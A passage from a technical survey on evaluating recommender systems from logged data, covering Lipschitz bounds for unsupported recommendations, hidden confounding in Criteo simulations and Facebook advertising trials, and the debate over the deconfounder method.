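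Doubling L to 1 widens the unseen user's range to between 0% and 16%, and the policy's to between 4% and 5.6%. The user's range is still 84% narrower than the Manski bound, but only because its upper limit is lower. Click rates are so low that even a modest allowance for change brings the lower limit to zero, the same as Manski's.

Unseen users don't tighten each other's bounds, because a limit that passes from a logged user through one unseen user to another takes a longer route than the direct one and is therefore looser. Khan and colleagues can thus use an explicit formula instead of solving a large optimization problem, and the computation grows with the square of the number of visits instead of, at worst, the fifth power. They also prove that, as the log grows, the bounds approach the tightest ones the assumptions allow.

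The condition compares different users' reactions to the same article, so if no user ever saw an article, only the Manski bound applies. Khan and colleagues leave bounds based on similarity between articles to future work. This is a serious gap for recommenders with huge catalogues, where many items may never be shown to anyone.

### The Yahoo results

Khan and colleagues computed both kinds of bound at four thresholds:

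| Threshold T | Visits with unsupported articles | Reduction in width compared with Manski, at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

On each affected visit, the target policy would pick an unsupported article about half the time. At T = 0.25, the Manski interval should therefore be about 8 percentage points wide and the narrower interval about 2 points. At T = 0.40, they should be about 2 points and 0.2 points wide.

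They also tried filling in the missing click rates with predictions from a logistic regression fitted to the reduced log. This overestimated the policies' values, and by more at lower thresholds, where the model had to extrapolate further. The bounds widened as the model's error grew, because more users were unsupported and those users were further from anyone in the log who had seen the articles, so the width of the bounds gave a warning that a single prediction would not have given.

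The check against the full random data was encouraging but not conclusive. For larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence interval from the random data, though often only slightly. The Manski bounds showed the same pattern even though their only assumption is certainly correct here, so Khan and colleagues attribute the small overlap to error in estimating V₁. That error may also explain part of the model's overestimate.

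### What data can reveal about L

A log can show that a value of L is too small. For example, if two groups of users at a distance of 0.1 both saw an article and their click rates differ by 10 percentage points, L must be at least 1.

Khan and colleagues show this with a standard dataset of yeast samples, each with eight measurements and one of four classes. They turned it into a log by having a policy guess each sample's class and recording whether the guess was right. The target policy guessed according to fitted probabilities, and the logging policy did the same except that it never guessed a class with a probability below 5%. They drew 10,000 artificial logs of each size and checked whether the fitted reaction model satisfied the Lipschitz condition wherever the log had support.

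| L | Condition held, 1,000 rows | Condition held, 5,000 rows | Condition held, 10,000 rows | Bounds contained the true value, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Manski | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

(The last column allows an error of one percentage point and counts the bounds as failing when the condition didn't hold.) L = 2 looked safe with 1,000 rows but failed the test with 10,000, and L = 3 might also fail with a larger log. The test also depends on the fitted model. Decision trees, for example, predict in jumps, so they can make reactions look far less smooth than they are, and Khan and colleagues recommend smoother models.

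No amount of data from the same policy can confirm that L is large enough for the users who never saw the article. Reactions may change gradually among users above the threshold and then drop sharply below it. How likely this is depends on why the logging policy has a gap there. If the threshold is an arbitrary value of a user score, there is little reason to expect reactions to change suddenly at that point. But if a site shows advertisements for car insurance only to people old enough to drive, reactions probably change abruptly at the threshold.

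### Choosing a distance

L is defined relative to a distance d between users. In the Yahoo analysis, d is the straight-line distance across the five user features, which all run from 0 to 1. Rescaling a feature, or adding one unrelated to news, would change which users count as similar. If the features are categorical and distance is the number of features on which two users differ, users one step apart may have very different tastes, so only a large L would be believable.

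Khan and colleagues warn against using the method when each user has very many features. Most users are then far from one another, so the bounds are loose, and they also become hard to estimate. The typical estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of visits and k the number of features, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the error requires about 128 times as much data with five features, and about four million times as much with twenty. An analyst could reduce the features to a handful, but would then have to argue that reactions vary smoothly with those few.

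### Deciding whether to launch

Uncertainty about L matters less when a company only has to decide whether to adopt a policy. Khan and colleagues recommend starting from what the new policy has to achieve and finding the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it. In their example, a company will adopt the policy with T = 0.3 only if its click rate is at least 4.5%. The lower bound meets that requirement as long as L is no more than 0.5, so the company can adopt the policy if it knows L is within that limit, even without knowing the exact value of L or the exact click rate.

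Using the bounds requires judging whether 0.5 is a believable limit on how fast the click rate changes with the feature. If users just above the cut-off click one of the withheld articles 5% of the time, then with L = 0.5 the click rate could fall to zero within a distance of 0.1, a tenth of the feature's full range. For a gradual feature, such as how often a person visits the site, this allows for a lot of change, so the assumption looks fairly safe.

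The bounds in this example do not include sampling error. For a click rate near 5%, the standard error over 10,086 visits is about 0.2 percentage points, so a lower bound of exactly 4.5% would be weak grounds for a launch. Khan and colleagues had no confidence intervals for bounds that rely on smoothness when they wrote the paper, because the estimates converge too slowly for the usual methods.

If the whole interval is below the requirement, the company should reject the policy. If the requirement falls inside the interval, the log can't show whether the policy meets it, and the company could show the withheld articles to a few of the users in question. In *Bellman–Whitney Envelopes*, Saravanan and Salla extend the bounds to policies that make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation for the next. Given the smoothness assumption, their method sorts actions into those that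 are certainly good, certainly bad or left ambiguous by the data.

### Assigning reviewers to papers

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used the same kinds of bounds in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* to study how conferences assign reviewers to papers, a matching problem much like recommendation. Computer science conferences make these assignments with software that scores each pair on signals such as the reviewer's bids (stated preferences) and the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work. After investigators found evidence of reviewers colluding to praise each other's papers, some conferences began to randomize assignments so that reviewers couldn't count on getting a particular paper. The randomization gave many alternative assignments some support. The outcome was each reviewer's rating of their own expertise on the paper, which is only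 a rough guide to review quality.

At a 2021 workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, the software that assigned reviewers weighted bids and text similarity equally. Manski bounds were enough to show that a weight on text similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 would have raised average expertise. This required a randomized log, because Manski bounds from a deterministic log always include the value under the current weights. Above 0.9, too many reviewer-paper pairs had had no chance of being assigned at the workshop for the bounds to give a clear answer.

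At the 2022 AAAI conference, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, unsupported pairs were so common that the Manski bounds were useless. Saveski and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions. The first was monotonicity: if one reviewer-paper pair scores at least as high as another on every signal, and higher on one, it has at least as much expertise. This held for 76.4% of the AAAI pairs they could compare this way. The second was a Lipschitz condition. For AAAI, they set L to 30, 40 and 100, so that fewer than 10%, 5% and 1% of observed pairs, respectively, violated the condition.

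These values of L typically allow only small differences in expertise, although they look large for a scale from 0 to 5. The median distance from an unsupported pair to the nearest observed pair was 0.0011, so the typical allowance was about 0.03 points with L = 30 and would be about 0.1 with L = 100. At larger distances the allowance grows quickly. With L = 30, a difference of 0.1 in just one of the three signals allows expertise to differ by a full point. Under both assumptions, and in several predictive models, assignments appeared worse when text similarity had little weight relative to matching subject areas. The effect of raising its weight well above the 0.75 in use remained unclear.

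Khan and colleagues criticize Saveski and colleagues for applying the Lipschitz condition to individual ratings, which vary by chance even between nearly identical pairs, and for fitting the data and computing the bounds in a single optimization. Khan and colleagues instead apply the condition to average reactions, which they estimate before computing the bounds. They say this gives better bounds.

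### Confidence intervals and thin support

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, give confidence intervals for a related problem, in which the treatment is a set of continuous amounts. Their method can also treat thinly supported cases as if they had no support, as Khan and colleagues had suggested for tiny propensities. This loses a little information, but the bounds then don't depend on a handful of heavily weighted rows.

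Koo and colleagues applied the method to pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. For cuts of up to 20% in seven classes of pesticide together, at least 97% of the exposures stayed within the range of the data, and the bounds agreed with a standard analysis. Cutting only one class, the neonicotinoids, would produce combinations that hardly occur in the valley, because farms tend to use several of the pesticides together. At a 20% cut, nearly half of the exposures fell outside the range of the data. The standard analysis found a lower risk of high blood pressure for every cut of 8% or more. With L set so that risk could change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, the new intervals included zero effect for every cut of 12% or more.

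## Hidden confounders at Criteo and Facebook

A log can contain plenty of data on every item and still put the items in the wrong order. This happens when it leaves out something that influenced both what the site showed and what people clicked. Suppose half of a site's users are keen and half are casual, and the log doesn't record which are which. Both groups like item A slightly better than item B, but keen users click far more on everything. The site shows B to 90% of keen users and 10% of casual users, and A to the rest. The complete figures for 10,000 visits would be:

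| Users | Item | Times shown | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | A | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Keen | B | 4,500 | 35% | 1,575 |
| Casual | A | 4,500 | 10% | 450 |
| Casual | B | 500 | 5% | 25 |

Without the first column, an analyst can only add up the clicks for each item. B has 1,600 clicks from 5,000 showings (32%), while A has 650 from 5,000 (13%). But if the site showed each item to everybody, A would get 25% and B 20%. B looks better in the log only because nine in ten of the people who saw it were keen.

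A team that trusted the log would switch everybody to B, expecting the click rate to rise from 22.5% to 32%, but it would fall to 20%. A longer log would not reveal the error, because a site where everybody clicks B 32% of the time and A 13% of the time would produce the same log.

Whether IPS gets this right depends on where the propensities come from. An analyst who estimates them by counting will find that the site showed each item on half of the visits, so every weight is 2 and the estimates are again 32% and 13%. If the site had stored the real propensity with each row, the estimate for always showing A would be (200 / 0.1 + 450 / 0.9) / 10,000, which is the correct 25%, and the analyst wouldn't need to know who was keen.

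### The case that platforms know their inputs

There is a good argument that recommender operators needn't worry about hidden confounders. In medicine, a doctor may choose a drug because a patient looks frail and never record that reason. A recommender is a program that responds only to its inputs. If a user's finances aren't among them, they can affect its choices only through inputs such as past purchases, so an analyst who adjusts for those inputs has also dealt with finances. Among visits with identical inputs, any variation in what the system shows comes from a random number generator, which is unrelated to users' tastes.

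Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo in Paris accept this argument in principle. They set aside a family of statistical methods for unobserved confounders because, they argue, past recommendations always depend on observed information. But they object that engineers keep throwing some of that information away.

### A feature used on Tuesday and dropped on Wednesday

Let x₁ be the features that a click model uses, and x₂ another recorded feature that affects clicks. If the system has never used x₂ to choose items, the model can safely ignore it. The trouble begins when the logging policy used x₂ and the next model leaves it out. For a given item a, the team wants to know the click rate among all users with features x₁:

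Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁), summing over the values of x₂

A model fitted without x₂ estimates something else:

Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁, a)

The two formulas differ only in the last term, where the first uses the mix of all users and the second uses the mix of users who saw item a. For item B in the example above, those mixes are 50% and 90% keen, which give 20% and 32%.

Merkov and colleagues simulate a team that makes this mistake without changing its method. The simulation has ten items, the two features have five possible values each, and every model trains only on the previous day's log.

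| Day | Features used to choose items | What the team does at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (random choice) | Fits a model with x₁ |
| 1 | x₁ | Fits a model with x₁ and x₂ |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | Decides x₂ isn't worth the engineering cost, fits a model with x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ | Fits a model with x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ | Fits a model with x₁ |

On Day 3 the click rate drops because the model picks the wrong item in some contexts. The team trained it the same way as the Day 1 model, but that training had worked because the policy that produced the Day 0 log didn't use x₂. The problem is gone by Day 4 because the Day 3 log also comes from a policy that didn't use x₂.

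From Day 1 on, the simulated system still chooses a small share of its recommendations at random, and the recovery depends on these random recommendations. In the keen-and-casual example, a team that wrongly switched everybody to B would soon learn from a few random showings of A that A gets 25% and B only 20%. Without random showings, the new log would have no rows for A, and the mistake could last indefinitely.

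Waiting doesn't help if the team is running an A/B test of whether x₂ is worth having. In a second simulation, one group of users gets recommendations from a model with x₁, the other group gets them from a model with both features, and the team trains both models on the combined log. Part of that log always comes from a policy that uses x₂, so the smaller model remains confounded for as long as the test runs. The team has divided its users at random, as it should, but it is comparing the larger model with a damaged version of the smaller one. The test will therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of x₂. If each model trains only on its own group's log, the confounding disappears, at the price of a smaller sample for each. (Shared logs also let one group's behaviour affect the other group's recommendations, which is a form of interference.)

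### Separate models for clicks and sales

The third case involves no change over time. An advertiser that wants sales can split the prediction into two parts:

P(click and sale | a, x) = P(click | a, x) · P(sale | click, a, x)

Different teams often build the click model and the sale model. The sale model can learn only from visits that led to a click, so it has much less data, and the usual advice is to give it fewer features. Suppose the click model includes the user's device and the sale model does not. If people click item A mainly on phones, the system will show it mainly on phones. If people also rarely buy on phones, the sale model will attribute the low sales to A, and the system will then show A too rarely to desktop users.

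Neither team's work would look wrong from inside its own project. But the system uses both sets of features every day, so each new log is confounded for any model that lacks some of them. According to Merkov and colleagues, the same thing happens when one model decides whether to show a recommendation and another decides which one to show. They point out that adding a feature to one model therefore improves that model but confounds the logs for all the others.

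Their remedies follow from the two formulas. A team can safely add a feature to every model at once. After removing a feature from every model, it can wait until the training data no longer includes the old log, or it can fit a full model and average over the missing feature as in the first formula. Merkov and colleagues expect practitioners to dislike the second option because it requires fitting both a larger model and a model of x₂. Giving all the sub-models the same features would also work, but those with little data may then predict badly. A compromise is to give them a balancing score, a short summary of x₂ that captures its whole influence on what the system shows. The propensity is one such summary, which is why storing 0.9 or 0.1 with each row was enough in the first example. If the live system has to stay simple, the team can train one model on all the features and use it to search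 for the best simple policy.

How much harm these mistakes do in practice is unknown. Merkov and colleagues present only simulations, and they call their view that most technology companies have no strategy against this kind of confounding "reasonable speculation". They hold it because many systems are known to consist of several sub-models, while no published paper describes such a strategy. That is fairly weak evidence, because companies publish little about how they train their models. The mechanism itself is not in doubt, though, and it is plausible that two teams on a large software project would use different features.

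### Choosing a policy when the inputs are gone

Public datasets often contain only items and reactions, so the analyst has no inputs to adjust for. Researchers who use these datasets commonly estimate propensities by counting how often each item appears. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) ask whether an analyst in this position can at least pick the best of several candidate policies.

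They write the bias of IPS with estimated propensities, π̂₀(a), as

bias = E( r · π(a) · ( 1 / π̂₀(a) − 1 / π₀(a | x) ) )

for a target policy π that doesn't depend on x. For always showing B in the keen-and-casual example, keen users' clicks contribute 0.45 × 0.35 × (2 − 1/0.9), or 14 percentage points, and casual users' clicks contribute 0.05 × 0.05 × (2 − 10), or −2 points. The total is 12 points, the gap between 32% and 20%. But the formula contains the true propensity π₀(a | x), which is the very thing the analyst lacks, so the log can't reveal how large the bias is.

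The usual checks on a log also cannot reveal whether there is any bias. One check compares how often each item appears with its propensity, but here the two agree automatically because the analyst obtained the propensities by counting. The other checks whether the average weight is 1, as it should be if nothing is missing. Jeunen and London prove that the average is still 1, for any target policy, when the propensities come from counts that ignore the confounder. The average weight can still help detect missing support, but an average of 1 is not evidence against confounding.

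Their own example has a niche item and an item with general appeal. One group of users always likes the niche item and the other never does, while everybody likes the general item 70% of the time. The logging policy knows the groups and usually gives each user the better item, but it sometimes errs. If the groups are equally large and the policy errs on 10% of visits, 90% of the users who see the niche item are in the group that likes it, so its success rate in the log is 90%. If everybody saw it, its success rate would be only 50%. An analyst using the log would therefore rate the niche item 20 points above the general one, when it is actually 20 points worse.

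In this equal-groups case, the estimates rank the policies correctly only if the logging policy errs on more than 30% of visits. Jeunen and London find the same pattern in simulations with two million rows, where the estimates pick the right policy only when the logging policy is fairly close to random. The log of a system that personalizes well is therefore especially misleading to anyone who doesn't have the system's inputs.

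If the inputs were saved but the probabilities weren't, it may be possible to reconstruct the probabilities. Athey and colleagues suggest feeding a saved context back into the algorithm several times and counting how often the output has the feature of interest, such as a friendly tone. This requires the algorithm as it was at the time, but no model of how users' characteristics affect what they see. Providers of large language models have kept many old versions available, but Athey and colleagues note that this is not common for recommender systems.

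### Exposure that the platform did not choose

The argument that platforms know their inputs covers only the choices that platforms make. People also find items by searching, by following links from other sites and by seeing what their friends share. Someone who searches for a film by title has usually already decided to watch it, for reasons that aren't in any log. If the training data include that viewing, the film will seem more attractive than it would be if recommended to someone who hadn't asked for it.

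Xiao and colleagues list social influence and public opinion among the confounders that recorded features can't capture, and cite evidence that people's ratings follow a different distribution after they read others' opinions. Such influences matter most when users themselves choose what to watch or rate. *PUID* (2026), which presents a method for training recommenders under hidden confounding, describes the problem as widespread and sorts existing remedies into those that allow for a confounder of limited strength and those that use other data.

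Even within a recommended list, users decide how far to scroll, so they partly determine which items they see. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing users by what the system delivered instead of what they saw, because the platform made all of those choices. Statisticians call this approach intention to treat. However, it measures the effect of placing an item in the list, which will be smaller than the effect of seeing it if many people never scroll that far.

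### Fifteen advertising trials

Facebook advertising provides an unusually good test of how well adjustment works, because the company has both detailed records and randomized trials of the same campaigns. Whether someone sees an ad there depends on that person's habits as well as on the platform. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 American trials with 500 million user records and 1.6 billion ad impressions.

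In each trial, Facebook randomly divided the campaign's target audience into a test group, whose members could see the ad, and a control group, whose members could not. When the ad won an auction for a place on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The researchers measured the ad's effect as lift:

lift = (purchase rate of people who saw the ad − their rate without it) / their rate without it

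In one retailer's campaign, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group made a purchase. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the ad must have raised those people's purchase rate by about 0.012 / 0.37, or 0.033 percentage points. Their actual rate was 0.079%, so it would have been 0.046% without the ad, a lift of 73%.

Gordon and colleagues then threw away the control group, to put themselves in the position of an advertiser who had run no trial. They compared people in the test group who saw the ad with people who didn't, and tried to remove the differences between them with six methods based on matching, weighting and regression. The simplest matched people by age and gender. The other five could also draw on Facebook account details, census data for the user's neighbourhood, recent activity on Facebook, and a score summarizing thousands of behaviours that Facebook used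 to find likely customers. Results for purchases in three of the campaigns were:

| Campaign | Share of test group who saw the ad | Lift in the trial | Lift with no adjustment | Lift with all the data, five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 26 million users | 37% | 73% | 216% | 37% to 100% |
| Online shop, 71 million users | 6.6% | 2.4% | about 3,950% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Retailer, 10 million users | 81% | 2.4% | 25% | −14% to −12% |

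(The unadjusted figures follow from the purchase rates in the paper. The paper prints 316% for the first campaign, but that is the ratio of the two rates, 0.079% and 0.025%, and not the lift.)

Without a trial, an advertiser in the first campaign would have had five answers and no way to know which to believe, even though one method arrived at 74%. In the second campaign, people who saw the ad were about 40 times as likely to buy as people who didn't, and almost none of that difference was due to the ad. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the targeting system had plenty of room to pick out likely buyers because a very small share of people saw the ad. In the third campaign, adjustment made a slightly helpful ad look harmful.

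The estimates for purchases were off by more than a factor of three in half of the trials, whichever method the researchers used. Most were too high, although some were much too low, and no method was reliably better than the rest. The groups looked well matched on the recorded data, so the standard checks did not reveal the problem. To explain the error in the estimate for the online shop's campaign, a missing variable would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded data.

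Gordon and colleagues identify three reasons likely buyers see more ads. People have to be online to see an ad, and those who are online a lot also shop online more. The delivery system learns during the campaign which kinds of people buy, and shows them the ad more often. Competing advertisers also affect who sees an ad, since mothers will see it less if another company bids heavily for them. Facebook's own computers handle the last two processes, so in principle their inputs were available.

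### More trials and better models

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tested whether more data about users and more flexible models would help. It examined 663 Facebook trials using more than 5,000 features, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely each user was to respond to the ad and up to a month of each user's earlier dealings with the advertiser. Many trials measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

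They used two methods, both with deep neural networks. One sorts users into 100 narrow bands by their estimated probability of seeing the ad, and compares those who saw it with those who didn't inside each band. The other, double machine learning, combines that probability with a separate prediction of who will buy. It fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, which prevents chance patterns from distorting the result. It did better than the first method, but still had large errors:

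| Outcome | Median lift in the trials | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 19% | 107 points |
| Late steps, such as buying or registering | 6% | 62 points |

In a working-paper version with slightly different figures, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) also report that double machine learning came closer to the trial result than a raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases. However, it removed at least 80% of the error in only a fifth to two fifths of cases, depending on the outcome. Both methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were large even for new customers.

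The three researchers blame the data rather than the models. Facebook decides whether to show an ad at each auction, using predictions that it updates continuously. The median campaign lasted 30 days, but the study's records of users' characteristics and interests came from the Sunday before each campaign, and Facebook's prediction of each user's response came from the first auction that included that user. To reconstruct who saw an ad and why, an analyst would need to know whether the ad took part in each auction, won it and then appeared on the screen, along with all the inputs at that moment. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day with hundreds of data points in each, on systems that belong to many teams. The researchers doubt that anybody could make a business case for storing all this data when trials are cheaper.

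This is the best evidence against relying on the argument that platforms know their inputs. Facebook's computers had the inputs when they made each decision, but the inputs were no longer available when analysts measured the results. Some evidence suggests that better records would help. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads, kept data on each bid, and obtained an estimate that agreed with a randomized trial.

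Gordon and colleagues observe in the earlier study that an analyst with complete records of a fully deterministic ad system, including its exact data and rules, would find no comparable people who missed the ad. Some useful randomness remained in the Facebook trials, for instance in when people happened to visit and how campaigns paced their spending, but Gordon and colleagues expect better targeting to reduce it.

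### From advertisements to recommendations

These error sizes shouldn't be applied directly to recommender logs. An ad usually has a small effect on something people might do anyway. In the online shop's campaign, the ad added about 0.05 percentage points to a purchase rate of 2.1%, so even slight differences between the groups could affect purchases more than the ad did. By contrast, nobody can click a recommendation that isn't on the screen, and the differences between items are often large. Consistent with this, the 15-trial study's estimates were better for registrations and page views, which people seldom reached without the ad, than for purchases.

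The advertising studies also differ in that they compare people who saw an ad at some time during a campaign with people who never did, many of whom were not on Facebook much. A recommender log has a row only when somebody visits, so a comparison between two items at least involves people who all visited. But a company that wants to know whether recommending a certain kind of video makes people renew a subscription months later has a problem much more like advertising, because people renew for many reasons and any one recommendation has a small effect.

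Adjustment worked in a large study by Eckles and Bakshy (2017), *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They measured how much more likely Facebook users were to share a web link after seeing that a friend had shared it. Facebook had withheld the story about the friend's post from the News Feed for a small random selection of user-link pairs, which gave the researchers an experiment with 220 million observations. They then replaced its control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the link.

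The raw comparison overstated the friend's influence by 320%, mostly because friends tend to like the same things and would have shared some of the same links anyway. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for a single measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias. A model that adjusted for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

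A link in a news feed is much closer to a recommendation than an ad for a shop is, so this result should carry considerable weight. It suggests that the choice of variables matters more than their number, since one relevant measure accounted for most of the bias reduction here, while 5,000 features were not enough in the advertising trials. But the estimate is an average over links to thousands of websites, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee that adjustment would rank two particular links correctly. Eckles and Bakshy also warn against expecting the same success with rare or new behaviours, for which there is little relevant history. Recommenders face that situation with newly uploaded videos and first-time visitors.

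## The deconfounder, and bounds on the confounders a log omits

Adjustment worked in the Facebook link-sharing study because the company had recorded the relevant past behaviour. When the relevant variable is missing, an analyst may still be able to infer it. In the example of keen and casual users, nobody recorded who was keen, but if the site shows keen users different items, the list of items each person saw is evidence of whether they are keen. One item per person is weak evidence, but hundreds may be enough to classify almost everyone correctly.

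In *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018), Wang, Liang and colleagues built a recommender on this idea. Their example is a film fan who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender would give the dramas little weight because there are only two. Wang and colleagues argue that the dramas deserve more weight because she was unlikely to come across them and liked both.

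### Inferring the missing variable

The method needs only a table of ratings. Let a(u, i) be 1 if user u rated film i and 0 otherwise. The method uses rating as a proxy for exposure, so a film that a user watched but didn't rate counts as unseen.

The first step models these ones and zeros and ignores the ratings themselves. It gives each user a short list of numbers π(u) and each film a list λ(i) of the same length, and chooses them so that the product π(u) · λ(i) predicts who saw what. The second step uses the fitted model to compute an expected exposure â(u, i) for every user and film. For the film fan, it is high for westerns and low for Korean dramas. Wang and colleagues call this number a substitute confounder. The third step includes it in a model of the ratings:

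y(u, i) = θ(u) · β(i) · a(u, i) + γ(u) · â(u, i) + noise

The product θ(u) · β(i) comes from matrix factorization, a standard recommender technique, and matches a user's tastes to a film's attributes. The coefficient γ(u) lets that user's ratings vary with expected exposure. To recommend films, the system sets a(u, i) to 1 for every unseen film and ranks those films by predicted rating.

The justification is that a hidden influence on many exposures makes them correlated. If π(u) accounts for all the correlation between the films a person saw, it should also account for any confounder that affected several of them. A confounder that affects exposure to only one film creates no such correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that no single-film confounder exists, and prove that the method is unbiased as the number of films goes to infinity.

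They tested it on two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. In one, 15,400 Yahoo users had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 users also rated ten random songs each. In the other, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had picked and 16 random ones. A third test used films from MovieLens. The average squared errors of the predicted ratings were:

| Method | Songs, random | Coats, random | Films, chosen by users |
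|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 1.963 | 1.422 | 2.926 |
| With IPS weights | 1.893 | 1.358 | 2.609 |
| Deconfounded | 1.768 | 1.341 | 2.554 |

The film column is weaker evidence, because users had chosen the films in the test set too. Averaging the error film by film stops popular films from dominating, but it doesn't measure what people would think of films they avoided. For new users rating coats, however, the deconfounded version of this model did worse than the ordinary one (1.540 against 1.490). The IPS baseline used propensities from a preset formula based on the star rating, so better propensities might have narrowed the gap.

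### Two models that fit the same data

The recommender is an application of the deconfounder, a more general method that Wang and Blei had proposed for problems with many simultaneous causes. In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) used an example to show that a perfect model of the exposures can still leave the effect undetermined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted his example to recommenders in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*.

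Suppose half of all users have some hidden trait. Take 100 users with the same viewing history, which includes a certain film. From the exposure model, the analyst knows that 10 of them have the trait, but not which 10. The log shows that 60 of the 100 liked the film. Two models of their reactions are:

| | Users with the trait who liked it | Users without it who liked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
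| First model | 0 of 10 | 60 of 90 | 60 of 100 |
| Second model | 10 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 60 of 100 |

Both fit the data exactly. But if everybody had this viewing history, half of the audience would have the trait. The first model then implies that 33% would like the film, and the second that 78% would. (The paper says that 20% of the group have the trait, but its range of 33% to 78% requires 10%.)

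Recording more films makes the trait easier to infer, but D'Amour shows that this creates a different problem. Suppose the trait can be inferred with certainty from the history, and none of the 100 users has the trait. The log then contains nobody with both the trait and this history, so support fails. The possible range is now 30% to 80%, slightly wider than before. He proves that, in general, if the confounder makes a difference, the effect is identified only under restrictions on how reactions depend on the exposures and the confounder.

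He also showed the practical danger in a simulation with 15,000 observations. Adding a weak penalty to the fitting procedure, a kind of setting engineers routinely adjust, moved the estimate almost anywhere within the possible range.

### The dispute with Wang and Blei

In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) disputed the premise itself, arguing that a variable that makes exposures independent of one another need not make them independent of how people would react. They followed this with a small example in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). In recommender terms, suppose two films each reach half of a site's users, with no correlation between them. The users who saw exactly one of the films are cheerful and enjoy everything, while those who saw both or neither enjoy nothing. Seeing either film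 is, on its own, unrelated to cheerfulness. An exposure model has no correlation to explain, even though the two exposures together identify exactly who is cheerful.

Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, had already replied to the first critique by saying that their theory requires a "pinpointed" substitute, which the exposures determine exactly. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, restated the assumptions using a refinement that Imai and Jiang had suggested. Some variable must both explain all the dependence between exposures and, together with the recorded features, remove all confounding. The exposures must also determine every variable that minimally explains their dependence. The counterexample breaks the second requirement because its substitute confounder is a coin flip that the exposures don't determine.

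In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, calling the result "unsurprising and uncontroversial". They still dispute the theorems that turn this result into estimates of effects. If the viewing history determines the trait, some of the formulas require the average reaction of people who cannot exist, because they would have the trait and a history that only people without it can have. Wang and Blei acknowledge that a pinpointed substitute violates the support condition for the full set of exposures, and they make further technical assumptions to get around this.

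One way around this problem is to estimate the effects of only a few exposures at a time. The deconfounded recommender does this for one film at a time, so Wang and colleagues say that D'Amour's examples don't contradict their result. Imai and Jiang, in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), welcomed the method as novel and intuitive but warned that the extra restrictions might severely limit its use.

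Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, prove that the deconfounder works only if each confounder affects infinitely many exposures. In that case, an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the exposures also becomes unbiased, without an exposure model. They also repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, and neither method reliably beat the other.

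They also returned to Wang and Blei's main case study, which estimates how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Both methods estimated that the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears for about 200 seconds in Marvel films, raised revenue more than eightfold, a contribution of $15.5 billion. Simply adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable results. A budget influences the choice of many actors at once, so it is the kind of confounder the method should have found.

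Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when the causes affect one another, as in a time series. This may be a bigger obstacle for recommender logs than any of the counterexamples. Someone who watches the first episode of a series is more likely to see the second, and recommenders use past viewing to decide what to show next. In an exposure model, the resulting correlations would appear as hidden tastes. Wang and Blei also say the method is no "turnkey solution" and doesn't excuse researchers from trying to measure confounders.

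### What a proxy adds

Researchers can tell the two models apart with a proxy, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden trait but does not itself affect the reaction. Zhang and colleagues suggest the average price of a user's recent purchases as a proxy for socio-economic status.

Suppose 20 of the 100 users in the example are big spenders, and 8 of those 20 have the trait. Of the other 80, only 2 have it. The two models now make different predictions:

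| | Big spenders who like the film | Others who like the film |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 of 20 (40%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Second model | about 15 of 20 (73%) | about 45 of 80 (57%) |

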